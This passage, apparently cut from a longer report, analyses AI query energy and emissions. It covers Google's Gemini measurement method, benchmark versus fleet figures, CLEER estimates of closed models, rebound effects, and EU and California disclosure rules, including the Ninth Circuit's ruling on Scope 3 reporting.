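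If all of Mistral's 1.14 g came from electricity at 380 g/kWh, generating the answer would use 3 Wh. The company's analysis covers greenhouse gases, water and resource depletion but doesn't give the energy used per answer, so outsiders can't tell how much of the total comes from electricity, from making the hardware or from underused servers.

### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

Google's figure is the only one of the three with a published method detailed enough to follow. Elsworth and colleagues worked in six steps:

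1. They listed every model behind the Gemini app, including small supporting models that classify, rank or route prompts.
2. They identified the machines running each model and read the power at the machines' power supplies. They also recorded how long each machine was assigned to the model and how much of that time it was idle.
3. They multiplied power by time for every machine and hour, and added building overhead using the PUE of each site.
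4. They divided each model's energy by the number of user prompts it handled, over at least a day.
5. They ranked the models by energy per prompt and counted text prompts up the ranking until they reached half of the total. The average for the model at that point is "the median prompt".
6. They multiplied the energy by the previous year's market-based carbon intensity, and added a share of the emissions from making the hardware and from Google's direct sources.

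Measurements at the power supply include electrical losses and the power used by fans, which the GPU's own sensor misses. Using real prompt counts correctly raises the figure per query when batches are half empty.

Elsworth and colleagues repeated the calculation as many benchmarks do, to show how much the boundary matters. They counted only the active AI chips in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, where the chips were busiest.

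| Component | Whole fleet | Most efficient tenth of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Processors and memory beside them | 0.06 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 0.01 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

The benchmark-style figure is 0.10 Wh, shown in the top right corner. The full figure is 2.4 times as large. Including the whole fleet instead of only the best sites raises it by a factor of 1.4, and counting energy used beyond the chips raises it by a factor of 1.7.

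Many studies measure only GPUs, so the second factor is useful for adjusting their figures. Journalists at MIT Technology Review doubled such measurements to account for the rest of the data centre, but Google's data suggest that multiplying by 1.72 is more accurate, at least for a company with very efficient buildings. That would raise Chung and colleagues' figure for a conversation from 0.05 Wh to about 0.09 Wh.

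### What the Google figure leaves out

Oviedo and colleagues object that provider disclosures usually describe a single representative query, which hides how energy use changes with the length of the text and the way the model runs. Google's "median" is the average for a single model, the one that serves the middle prompt, so it can hide how much energy other models use. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a small model averaging 0.24 Wh per prompt and 40% go to a large one averaging 2 Wh. The median is then 0.24 Wh and the mean is 0.94 Wh, and doubling the large model's energy use would not change the median.

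Elsworth and colleagues report the median because a small share of prompts, either very long or served by little-used models, uses a disproportionate amount of energy. These outliers vary a lot over time and would pull the mean away from the typical prompt. The median is a reasonable choice for showing how much energy an ordinary prompt uses, but estimating a company's total emissions requires the mean, which Google did not publish.

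In Microsoft's simulation, a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 GWh, or an average of 0.73 Wh each. Without the fleet factor, the average is 0.56 Wh, which is 1.8 times the median of 0.31 Wh. If one query in ten is long, the average with the fleet factor rises to 1.7 Wh, although most users' queries have not changed.

The method also affects how to read Google's claim that energy per prompt fell 33-fold in a year. The claim implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 3 Wh that people were then quoting for ChatGPT. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. Because the median follows a single model, moving most users to a smaller one can cut it sharply in a day. That saves energy for those users, but a 33-fold drop in the median isn't the same as a 33-fold improvement across the service.

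Google does not state the length of the median prompt or answer, the hardware mix or which models its figure covers. A later fall in the figure could therefore come from shorter answers as easily as from greater efficiency. Google acknowledges that its paper doesn't meet every aim of earlier studies, such as controlling for differences in hardware, and argues for measuring whole products in use. That argument is reasonable, but the length of the text can be reported alongside a product figure.

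The market-based carbon figure has drawn attention because it is so small. Readers can correct it because the paper reports both carbon intensities, and the location-based result is the 0.093 g calculated above.

Elsworth and colleagues leave out training, deferring it to later work. Michigan Engineering (2026) estimates that answering requests uses 80% to 90% of AI's energy. If the rest is training, including it would add 11% to 25% to the energy of the average answer. Mistral, one of the few providers to publish a training figure, reports 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for Mistral Large 2, as much as 18 billion of its 400-token answers emit. Mistral gives the total as of "18 months of usage", so some of it may come from use. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025, according to Oviedo and colleagues, and would reach 18 billion in about a week. A less popular model might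 never reach that number, and training would then account for more than half of its footprint.

Google also leaves out users' devices and the networks outside its control. Its water figure of 0.26 mL per prompt, or five drops, similarly covers only cooling at the data centre. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that researchers put the real amount far higher once they include the water that power plants use. The article appeared in November 2026, a year and a half after the measurement, which suggests that a single disclosure can stay in circulation for a long time.

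### Why bench tests give higher figures

Oviedo and colleagues conclude that several prominent estimates overstate the energy of a query by 4 to 20 times because those estimates are based on conditions that large services avoid. Their estimate starts from the formula in the first worked example. They drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE, fixed the prompt at 500 tokens, and took the speeds from benchmarks of fully loaded servers. The 0.31 Wh figure is the median across three open models: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron Ultra 253B.

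The 4 to 20 comes from setting these results beside earlier ones, including two based on estimates by the International Energy Agency (IEA):

| Earlier figure | Model | Earlier figure, adjusted to 8 bits where possible | Microsoft's median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries | ChatGPT | 2.9 Wh | 0.31 Wh | 9 |
| AI Energy Score | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 11 |
| IEA | Mixtral 8x22B | 1.25 Wh | 0.06 Wh | 21 |
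| IEA | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 Wh | 0.63 Wh | 4 |

The second row is the most instructive because it is a measurement rather than a guess. Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* is a public benchmark that rates the energy efficiency of models from one to five stars. It runs each model on 1,000 prompts per task and records the energy the GPUs use. For text generation, the leaderboard uses H100s and 16-bit numbers and, as Elsworth and colleagues note, handles one request at a time. In the earlier tests on dense models, running one request at a time took 24 to 41 times as much energy per token as running a batch of 64.

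Hugging Face fixes the test conditions so that models can be compared. If every model runs on the same hardware in the same way, differences in the results come from the models and not from how well someone set up the server. This is sensible for a rating that only ranks models against each other. But multiplying the benchmark's watt-hours by the number of ChatGPT users isn't a reliable way to estimate the service's energy use.

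Even the ranking of models may change in a real service. Mixture-of-experts models gain less from batching than dense ones, with savings of 8- to 13-fold in the same tests, so a comparison at batch size 1 makes them look about two to five times better, relative to dense models, than a comparison at batch size 64 would.

Microsoft's adjustment to the benchmark figure is also debatable. Oviedo and colleagues divided the measured value of 1.72 Wh by 1.7 because 8-bit numbers speed up a busy server by about that much. But Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit models often used more energy than 16-bit ones at small batch sizes. Without the adjustment, the ratio is 19 instead of 11.

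Is the Microsoft estimate itself too low? All its authors work for a company that sells AI services, and the baseline assumes that servers are saturated, with enough simultaneous requests to keep every batch full. An outside check is available from ML.ENERGY, the University of Michigan benchmark that Chung and colleagues run, which imitates a busy service and measures only GPUs:

| Model | ML.ENERGY, GPUs only | Multiplied by Google's 1.72 | Microsoft's median |
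|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.04 Wh | 0.07 Wh | 0.09 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 Wh | 0.36 Wh | 0.39 Wh |

The average answers in the benchmark were 361 and 367 tokens, slightly longer than Microsoft's median. The estimates therefore hold up well for a busy service with short prompts, but they are much less reliable for long ones. Oviedo and colleagues list long prompts among the weak points of their model, and write that prefill would use substantially more energy with 100,000 input tokens. A coding agent's typical prompt is 68,000 tokens, which is not far from that.

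"Overstated" here means overstated relative to a saturated server. A company that runs a 70-billion-parameter model for a few dozen employees may often have only one request on the server at a time, so its energy per answer could well be close to the AI Energy Score figure, plus the energy the server uses while idle.

### Estimating closed models from their speed

Outsiders can't directly measure the power that Claude, GPT or Gemini uses, so some estimate it by timing the text as it arrives. Jegham and colleagues got their figure of 0.42 Wh for GPT-4o by assuming what hardware runs the service, estimating its power, and multiplying that by the time each answer takes.

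Generation speed is a poor guide to energy use unless the batch size is known. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, serving thirty users at once instead of one slows each user's text by only 13% but cuts the energy per token 22-fold. Any energy estimate based on speed therefore depends on the assumed batch size.

CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range) is a more careful attempt at the same problem. Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, released it on 29 September 2026. The company's founders, Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, also created the AI Energy Score, but CLEER does not use that benchmark's one-request rule.

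The group measured more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs. It varied the GPUs, the batch size, the serving software and the way the model was split across GPUs, so the results cover many conditions a provider might choose. It then matched each closed model to open ones that produce text at a similar speed, and estimated its energy per token from the open models' measured power curves. Finally, it calibrated the estimates against the few figures providers have disclosed.

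Sustainable AI Group used a different approach for Gemini because Google runs it on its own chips, TPUs, whose energy use outsiders can't measure directly. It started from Google's published energy for the AI chips and scaled it using Gemini's observed speed, the chips' published power and assumptions about how Google deploys them. CLEER therefore can't be used to check Google's figure of 0.24 Wh, because part of that figure is one of its inputs.

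Its main findings are about differences between models and tasks:

- For the same task, the choice of model can change energy use more than 30-fold.
- The larger models in a family, such as Opus or Pro, used nearly four times as much energy on average as light ones such as Haiku or Flash.
- In about one comparison in five, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy.
- With the same model, a typical agentic session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one more than 100 times as much.
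- Newer models were not reliably more efficient than older ones.

The first finding has some support from a real service. Neuralwatt's *Reviewing K3, DSv4F, and GLM5.2 Models for Real-world Energy Impact* reports a day of energy data from a small company that hosts open models. Per thousand output tokens, Kimi K3 used 3.6 times as much energy as GLM 5.2, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 0.19 times as much, a 19-fold range across the three models.

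Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* probably understates some differences between models because it gives every model the same number of tokens, taken from public records of chats and coding sessions. This isolates energy per token but leaves out the extra tokens a model uses when it reasons at length before answering. The factor of 27 compares whole sessions, which can each contain many messages, so multiplying Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt by 27 would not give the energy of an agent session.

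The lack of a trend with release date and Google's 33-fold fall can both be right. CLEER compares models with one another, and companies keep releasing larger ones at the top of their range. Google's figure follows the model that serves its median prompt, which may be getting smaller while the flagship grows. Saporiti (2026), in *Uno studio ha stimato i consumi e le emissioni dell'intelligenza artificiale*, points to the gap between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and the more capable Claude Fable 5, and notes that OpenAI's and Google's newest models were still missing from the data in October. Anthropic's models had the highest estimates overall, but without a disclosure from Anthropic it is hard to know how much of the difference is real.

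The CLEER dashboard's carbon figures depend heavily on its default settings, which assume that a data centre burns gas on site at 640 g/kWh and has a PUE of 1.45, the US average. The computers behind Google's median prompt use about 0.22 Wh before building overhead. With CLEER's defaults, that energy corresponds to 0.20 g of operational emissions, about nine times the 0.023 g given by Google's own assumptions. The defaults are a cautious choice for a customer who knows nothing about where a model runs, but they don't fit a company with efficient buildings on an ordinary grid. Users can change both settings.

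Better data from providers would make most of this guesswork unnecessary, but little has appeared since the summer of 2025. Salesforce has added energy and carbon estimates to the documentation of a few of its models, covering both training and use. These models do specialised jobs such as matching names and accounts, so their estimates are of little use for understanding chatbots. Neuralwatt shows estimated energy per request on a live page, but only for open models. Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026), in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*, made their own outside estimates because the AI labs offer so little information.

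Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) found that none of the three big developers of closed models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published how its own models compare in energy use. Gamazaychikov told the outlet he hopes providers who think CLEER's numbers are badly wrong will prove it with their own data. Sustainable AI Group designed the system so that a provider's measurements can replace its estimates one model at a time.

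## Does a lower footprint per query lower total emissions?

A lower footprint per query reduces total emissions only if use grows more slowly than efficiency improves, and so far use has grown faster. The International Energy Agency reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use in data centres built for AI rose by 50% in 2025. It is less clear how much of that growth was caused by AI becoming more efficient.

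### Which factors are rising and which are falling

> total emissions = queries × tokens per query × energy per token × carbon intensity

The number of queries is rising quickly, although few companies publish counts. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, major AI companies reported three times as many active users as a year earlier and five times as much revenue. Tokens per query are also rising, because reasoning models generate longer outputs and agents process more input.

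Energy per token is falling. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) cites research showing that the computation needed for a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. Leading AI chips also do 30% to 40% more work per watt each year. Together these trends would cut energy about fourfold a year, so the rest of the IEA's tenfold fall would have to come from better serving, such as larger batches and prompt caching.

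Carbon intensity is changing much less. According to *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026), the United Nations University expects the world's data centres to use 935 TWh in 2030 and emit 399 million tonnes of CO2. WABE's copy of the same article gives 448 TWh and 189 million tonnes for 2025. That is 422 g/kWh in 2025 and 427 g/kWh in 2030, so nearly all the projected growth in emissions comes from using more electricity. For the United States, emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, attributes about 97% of the projected rise in data-centre emissions from 2024 to 2030 to higher electricity use, and the other 3% to changes in where companies build.

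Use can grow faster than efficiency improves, as a rough calculation shows. If energy per task fell tenfold in a year while electricity use rose by half, the number of tasks grew 15-fold. If the number of users tripled, the number of tasks per user grew fivefold. Some of this electricity went into training models, so the real growth in tasks per user could be smaller.

### A billion queries a day

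Oviedo and colleagues estimated how much electricity a service would need to answer a billion queries a day. An ordinary answer in their scenario has a median of 300 tokens and a long one has 5,000. The totals include building overhead, networking and spare capacity:

| Queries | Without further efficiency gains | With gains of 1.5- to 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 0.73 GWh a day | 0.33 GWh a day |
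| 10% long | 1.7 GWh a day | 0.8 GWh a day |

Long answers more than double the total, and the efficiency gains bring it almost back to its original level. Oviedo and colleagues chose the 10% share so that long queries would account for roughly half of all tokens, in line with traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter. With the lengths they assume, long queries account for closer to two thirds of tokens.

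The scenario assumes a billion queries a day, but ChatGPT alone was handling 2.5 billion by July 2025. If queries tripled, as the number of users did, the efficient service with 10% long queries would need 2.4 GWh a day, more than three times the original 0.73. Keeping the total at 0.73 GWh would take a sevenfold efficiency gain. That is plausible, since Oviedo and colleagues think companies could achieve 8- to 20-fold gains by combining better models, serving software and hardware. Another tripling of queries would require a further threefold gain.

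Agents could raise the total further. Sustainable AI Group puts the electricity use of an agent session at 27 times that of a chat session. At that ratio, total electricity use would rise 3.6-fold if a tenth of chat sessions became agent sessions, compared with 2.3-fold for the long queries in Microsoft's scenario.

The sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026 implies about 16 million user messages a day. At the earlier estimate of 3 Wh per message, the GPUs alone would use about 0.05 GWh a day. That is 7% of the electricity for a billion ordinary queries, from fewer than 2% as many messages.

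The IEA gives a much higher figure, about 50 Wh of GPU energy for a reasoning agent that makes four to six model calls. It scaled this up from AI Energy Score's tests, which run one request at a time, so the figure is probably too high for a busy service.

### What data centres emit in total

The most detailed recent estimate for the United States comes from a Harvard University study published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026 and summarised in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026). It combined available data with modelling to estimate the emissions of 403 of the largest US data centres from May 2024 to April 2025. These centres used 82 TWh of electricity, more than half of it from fossil fuels, and caused 25.7 million tonnes of CO2, more than Denmark emits in a year. *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* (CBS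 News, 2026) puts their share of US electricity at almost 2%.

Francesca Dominici, the study's senior author, said the emissions estimate is two to three times those in earlier studies. Outside experts told Borenstein and McDermott that the results were realistic and that modelling was reasonable because companies disclose so little. The total covers everything these data centres do, including ordinary cloud computing, so it isn't the footprint of AI alone. It also predates much of the recent growth in AI.

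Estimates for the whole world agree more closely on electricity than on carbon:

| Estimate | Year | Electricity | CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations University | 2025 | 448 TWh | 189 million tonnes |
| IEA | 2025 | 485 TWh | About 175 million tonnes |
| United Nations University | 2030 | 935 TWh | 399 million tonnes |
| IEA | 2030 | 950 TWh | Not given |
| IEA | 2035 | Not given | About 350 million tonnes |

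The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double from 175 million tonnes to 350 million tonnes by 2035. That is still lower than the university's forecast for 2030, even though the two expect almost the same electricity use in 2030, so the IEA evidently assumes cleaner power. Even at 350 million tonnes, data centres would cause only about 2% of the emissions from the world's electricity.

Companies' own reports also show rising totals. The consultancy Structure Research (2026) drew on reports from 33 data-centre providers and nine large cloud companies, and found that data-centre electricity use rose by 82% between 2020 and 2025. Emissions rose too, although average carbon intensity fell. The advocacy group Climate Action Against Disinformation gives a steeper rise for the biggest technology companies, 240% between 2022 and 2025. The property news outlet Bisnow found in *Data Center Owners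 Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* that a few companies had reduced their emissions by some measures, but none had by every plausible measure.

### How much of this comes from answering requests?

The IEA says that most of AI's energy use has shifted from training to inference (running finished models), but gives no percentage. Michigan Engineering's estimate for inference, mentioned earlier, is 80% to 90%.

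These shares allow a rough estimate of emissions from inference. IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, so they used at most 155 TWh in 2025. If 90% of that went to inference, inference would have used 140 TWh, or 29% of all data-centre electricity. At the average carbon intensities implied by the table, this would have caused 50 to 60 million tonnes of CO2.

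But chat can account for only a small part of 140 TWh. Even at 1 Wh per query, a high estimate, that much electricity would power about 380 billion queries a day for a year. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use only 3.6 TWh a year at that rate.

Either the rest goes to other work, such as agents, video generation and AI features inside search engines and business software, or training takes a larger share than Michigan Engineering estimates. Companies that publish per-query figures have not said how they will divide their planned capacity among these uses. Readers can therefore infer little about a company's total emissions from a fall in the energy its median chat prompt uses.

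### The argument that efficiency encourages more use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him as calling it "a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption. Better engines made coal power cheaper, so people found more uses for it.

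Economists call this the *rebound effect* and measure it as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out:

> rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) ÷ expected saving

Suppose a service uses 100 GWh a year and halves its energy per query. If use stayed the same, it would save 50 GWh. If the lower cost leads people to send 50% more queries, the service uses 75 GWh and saves 25 GWh, a rebound of 50%. If queries double, the rebound is 100% and the service saves nothing. Above 100%, total energy use rises, which *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) calls backfire. That paper cites simulations with long-run rebounds of 50% and 87%, but these cover whole economies, so they are weak evidence about AI.

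*Expert Assessment* (2025) applies the argument to AI, drawing on work by Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford. It argues that AI companies compete for growth, so they use efficiency gains to expand their markets, increase production and create new demand. Its clearest example is Meta, which reported in 2022 that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because those gains encouraged new uses.

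A direct rebound requires improved efficiency and elastic demand, meaning demand that responds strongly to price, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025). If the price falls in proportion to energy use per query, total energy use rises (known as backfire) only when a 1% price cut increases use by more than about 1%.

For language models, though, the price depends far more on hardware than on electricity. Lower clock speeds save only electricity, so they give a provider little reason to cut prices and should cause little rebound. Larger batches reduce both electricity and GPU time, so they could cause much more rebound.

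### Why data centres have used less than forecasters feared

Efficiency gains have held down data-centre electricity use before. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites a period in which workloads grew by 340% but energy use by only 20% to 70%. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 61% to 73%.

Forecasters who underestimated such gains made large errors. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 warning that the internet could consume half of US grid electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at around 2%. A 2015 projection put data centres at 8,000 TWh in 2030, more than eight times the IEA's current forecast of 950 TWh. But Oviedo and colleagues give the updated estimate for 2030 as 600 to 800 TWh, which is already below the IEA's forecast.

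Data-centre electricity use has also grown in waves. It doubled between 2000 and 2005 and again between 2017 and 2022, according to *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the IEA's 2025 report. Each surge ended when companies cut costs with more efficient software and hardware. The IEA expected this pattern to continue, but accepted that cheaper AI would lead to much greater use.

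This history is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extend the current growth rate. It is weaker evidence that total energy use will fall, because energy use rose even in the period when efficiency improved most. It also doesn't rule out a rebound, since cheaper computing may have caused part of the 340% growth in workloads.

Some of the earlier gains are also hard to repeat. Moving from an older data centre with a PUE of 1.6 to one at 1.2 cuts total energy by a quarter, but Google's fleet already averages 1.09 and could save at most another 8% this way. Demand may now have a higher limit, because people can read only so many chat answers in a day, while agents can keep working when nobody is waiting for them, as the IEA points out.

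### How to tell a rebound from other growth

Lower costs did not necessarily cause the rise in users and revenue, though the pattern looks like elastic demand. Models also became more capable, companies advertised them, and employers introduced them at work. Some of this growth would have happened even if energy per token had stayed the same.

The cleanest test would be a price cut on a model that otherwise stays the same. Researchers could compare the change in its token use with that of similar models whose prices didn't change. If the price and the energy per token both halve, and use grows by 30% more than in the comparison group, the rebound is 30%. If use grows no faster than in the comparison group, the growth had other causes. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter would suit this test because customers pay by the token and can switch models easily, though they may respond more strongly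 to prices than the public does.

People with free accounts or fixed subscriptions don't pay per token. For them, a rebound would occur when a provider uses its savings to raise usage limits, turn on reasoning by default or add AI answers to a product that didn't have them. A useful record would include the date of each change, the cost of running the service at the time, and the number of tokens processed before and after. Internal documents could also show whether the company would have launched the feature at the old cost.

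A shortage of power complicates these tests. At a site that already uses all the electricity it can get and has customers waiting, the rebound is 100% for as long as the shortage lasts. An efficiency gain there could still reduce total emissions if it leads the company to build fewer data centres elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to compare construction plans made before and after the gain, as well as the site's electricity bills.

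## What must providers report, and what would useful reporting contain?

Neither the EU nor the United States requires providers to publish the energy use or emissions of a single answer. As of December 2026, developers of general-purpose models must document each model's energy use for EU regulators, who see it only if they ask. Operators of large data centres in the EU report on each building, and California requires large companies to publish their total emissions. Customers can't use any of these figures to compare two services, because the figures don't show how full a provider's batches are or how many of its machines sit idle.

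| Rule | Who reports | What | Level | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Known or estimated energy use | Model | No, regulators can request it |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy, water, waste heat, renewable power | Building | Mainly as national and EU totals |
| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | Large companies, phased in by 2029 | All emissions | Company | Yes |
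| California's SB 253 | US companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state | Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Company | Yes |

*AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026) reports that the corporate directive would eventually apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the EU has already narrowed and delayed it. The United States has no federal equivalent. The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote climate disclosure rules in 2024, never enforced them and has since moved to scrap them. Some other countries have adopted the International Sustainability Standards Board's standards, which also call for company-level reporting, but some of these countries have kept them voluntary.

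### What developers must record about a model

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 53 covers *general-purpose models*, which can do many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption. If they don't know it, they can estimate it from the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a guide from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they fall into the Act's "systemic risk" category.

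Developers can meet this duty by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it fill in a standard form for each model. Under the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, developers share the information meant for regulators only when the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, requests it and states a legal basis and purpose. Developers must also keep old versions of the form for ten years after releasing the model.

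The form's topics include energy consumption during both training and inference, according to the law firm AKD's summary, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. For inference, though, developers enter the number of operations for a benchmark task they describe themselves. That number is a poor measure of energy use, because a larger batch can cut the energy per token many times over without changing the number of operations.

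Developers can also leave gaps in their reporting. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman in October 2025 that the Code excuses missing energy data that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman has since asked the Commission to clarify the possible mismatch between the Code and the Act.

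The Green Software Foundation, an industry body that writes standards for measuring software emissions, objects more broadly that the Act requires figures for energy but not carbon and leaves out the emissions from making hardware. It also objects that the Act sets no standard method, so two developers could document the same model differently.

The Commission has been slow to supply a method. In February 2026 it moved the task down its list of priorities, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). Two months later it opened a consultation on measuring AI's energy use and emissions, as Spencer Jones (2026) reported in *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight*. The consultation has closed, and the Commission plans to use the responses to develop a measurement framework and possibly a label,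 according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

An energy-efficiency label would be public, so it could help customers more than the documentation does. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* points out that the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for one. The EU would probably need new legislation to make a label compulsory.

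Enforcing the existing duty has become more realistic. The European Commission adopted procedural rules in 2026 for evaluating general-purpose models, and the Act allows it to fine developers that break their obligations. Neither the rules nor the fines make the energy figures public.

### What data centres report about a building

The Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres in the EU to report every year if their computing equipment has an installed power of at least 500 kW. A 2024 regulation lists what they must report, including total energy use, the energy that reaches the computers, water use, reused heat and renewable power. The Commission calculates PUE and other indicators from these figures. It publishes only averages and totals for countries and the EU, so the public can't look up figures for the data centre that serves a particular model. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act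 of 2023 set a lower threshold of 300 kW and also limited PUE.

The Commission also consulted in April 2026 on a rating scheme for data centres, according to Spencer Jones. Ratings could help a company choose where to rent servers, but would be less useful for judging the service running on them, because PUE measures only the building's overhead.

PUE can get worse when an operator saves energy. Suppose a building's computers draw 1,000 kW and its cooling and power conversion draw 200 kW, of which half is fixed and half is proportional to the computers' load. Its PUE is 1.20. If the operator switches off idle servers that draw 200 kW, the computers' draw falls to 800 kW and the overhead falls to 180 kW. The building then uses 18% less electricity, but its PUE rises to 1.23.

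A regulator could try to find underused data centers by comparing the computers' actual energy use with their installed power. This method is also flawed, because idle servers draw power. If an idle server draws 2.7 kW and a fully loaded one draws 11.3 kW, as given earlier, a data center whose servers did no work would appear to run at 24% of capacity.

### California's first reports

California became the first US state to require emissions disclosures when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 253 in 2023 (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The law covers a company's emissions worldwide and uses the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's three categories. *Scope 1* is emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as a gas turbine beside its data centre. *Scope 2* is emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. *Scope 3* is all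 other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products.

Companies must report their emissions to both the public and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), according to a March 2026 summary by the trade association ECIA (2026). CARB's first-year rules took effect on 12 October 2026 (WilmerHale, *Climate Disclosure Update*, 2026), and the first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports were due on 10 November. The deadline applied to about 2,500 firms, including the big AI companies (Marketplace, *California attempts to track AI's carbon emissions*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had never published their emissions before.

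The first reports may still contain little about them. CARB's *California Corporate Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2026), the official guidance, let companies submit figures already prepared for other purposes, in their existing format. Companies could choose any credible source for the carbon intensity of their electricity. They didn't need *limited assurance*, a basic check by an outside auditor, although the statute requires it from 2026. A company that wasn't collecting emissions data in December 2024, and had no plans to, could send a letter saying so.

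That leniency applies only to the first year, but rented computing is a more lasting problem. OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, and Raimonde and Maxwell report that the two AI companies may be able to classify the resulting emissions as Scope 3. Servers that draw 100 MW around the clock, on electricity with a carbon intensity of 380 g/kWh, cause about 330,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year. If an AI company rents those servers and classifies their emissions as Scope 3, it could leave all of those emissions out of its Scope 1 and 2 totals.

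The owner of the data centre still has to count those emissions, but its total covers other work too. SpaceX, for example, powers its Colossus data centres near Memphis with gas turbines, and Anthropic pays billions of dollars to use capacity there. SpaceX's company total would combine emissions from Anthropic's share with those from SpaceX's own AI models and rockets. Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that "there's no line item for AI" in most or all of the technology industry's reports.

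### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

California planned to require Scope 3 reporting in 2027, so an AI company's report would have included emissions from the computing it rents. On 9 November 2026, the day before the first deadline, a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that this requirement probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It said the same of SB 261, a separate California law on climate-related financial risks, but allowed the Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports to go ahead.

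The judges treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. The government can regulate commercial speech more freely than most other speech. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority comparing these disclosures to "product warnings in capital markets". The majority also accepted studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

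The court applied a much stricter test to Scope 3 reporting because it concerns other companies' conduct. A reporting company has to collect data from its suppliers or use industry averages, and the court found that neither would be accurate enough to justify the burden. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges thought the state could instead encourage voluntary reporting or make its own estimates. The state had also submitted no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

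This is a preliminary ruling, and further appeals are possible. A lower court must now decide whether SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 part. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could fall too. Meanwhile, CARB is writing the reporting rules for 2027 and later years, according to its *Corporate Disclosure of Climate Data*.

The court's reasoning fits rented AI servers awkwardly. Someone else owns the machines, but the AI company chooses the model, often controls the batching software and knows how many tokens it has sold. An estimate from industry averages would indeed be poor, but metered energy from the data centre, matched with the AI company's own token counts, would be much better than the typical Scope 3 figure.

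### Voluntary standards and dashboards

Companies that report under SB 253 use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, so changes to this voluntary standard can affect compulsory reports. Its current rules for purchased electricity let a company match a year's use with clean power generated at any time in that year. In October 2025 the Protocol opened a consultation on a stricter version of market-based accounting, under which a company could count clean power only if a plant generated it in the same hour as the company used the electricity and on a grid that could deliver it.

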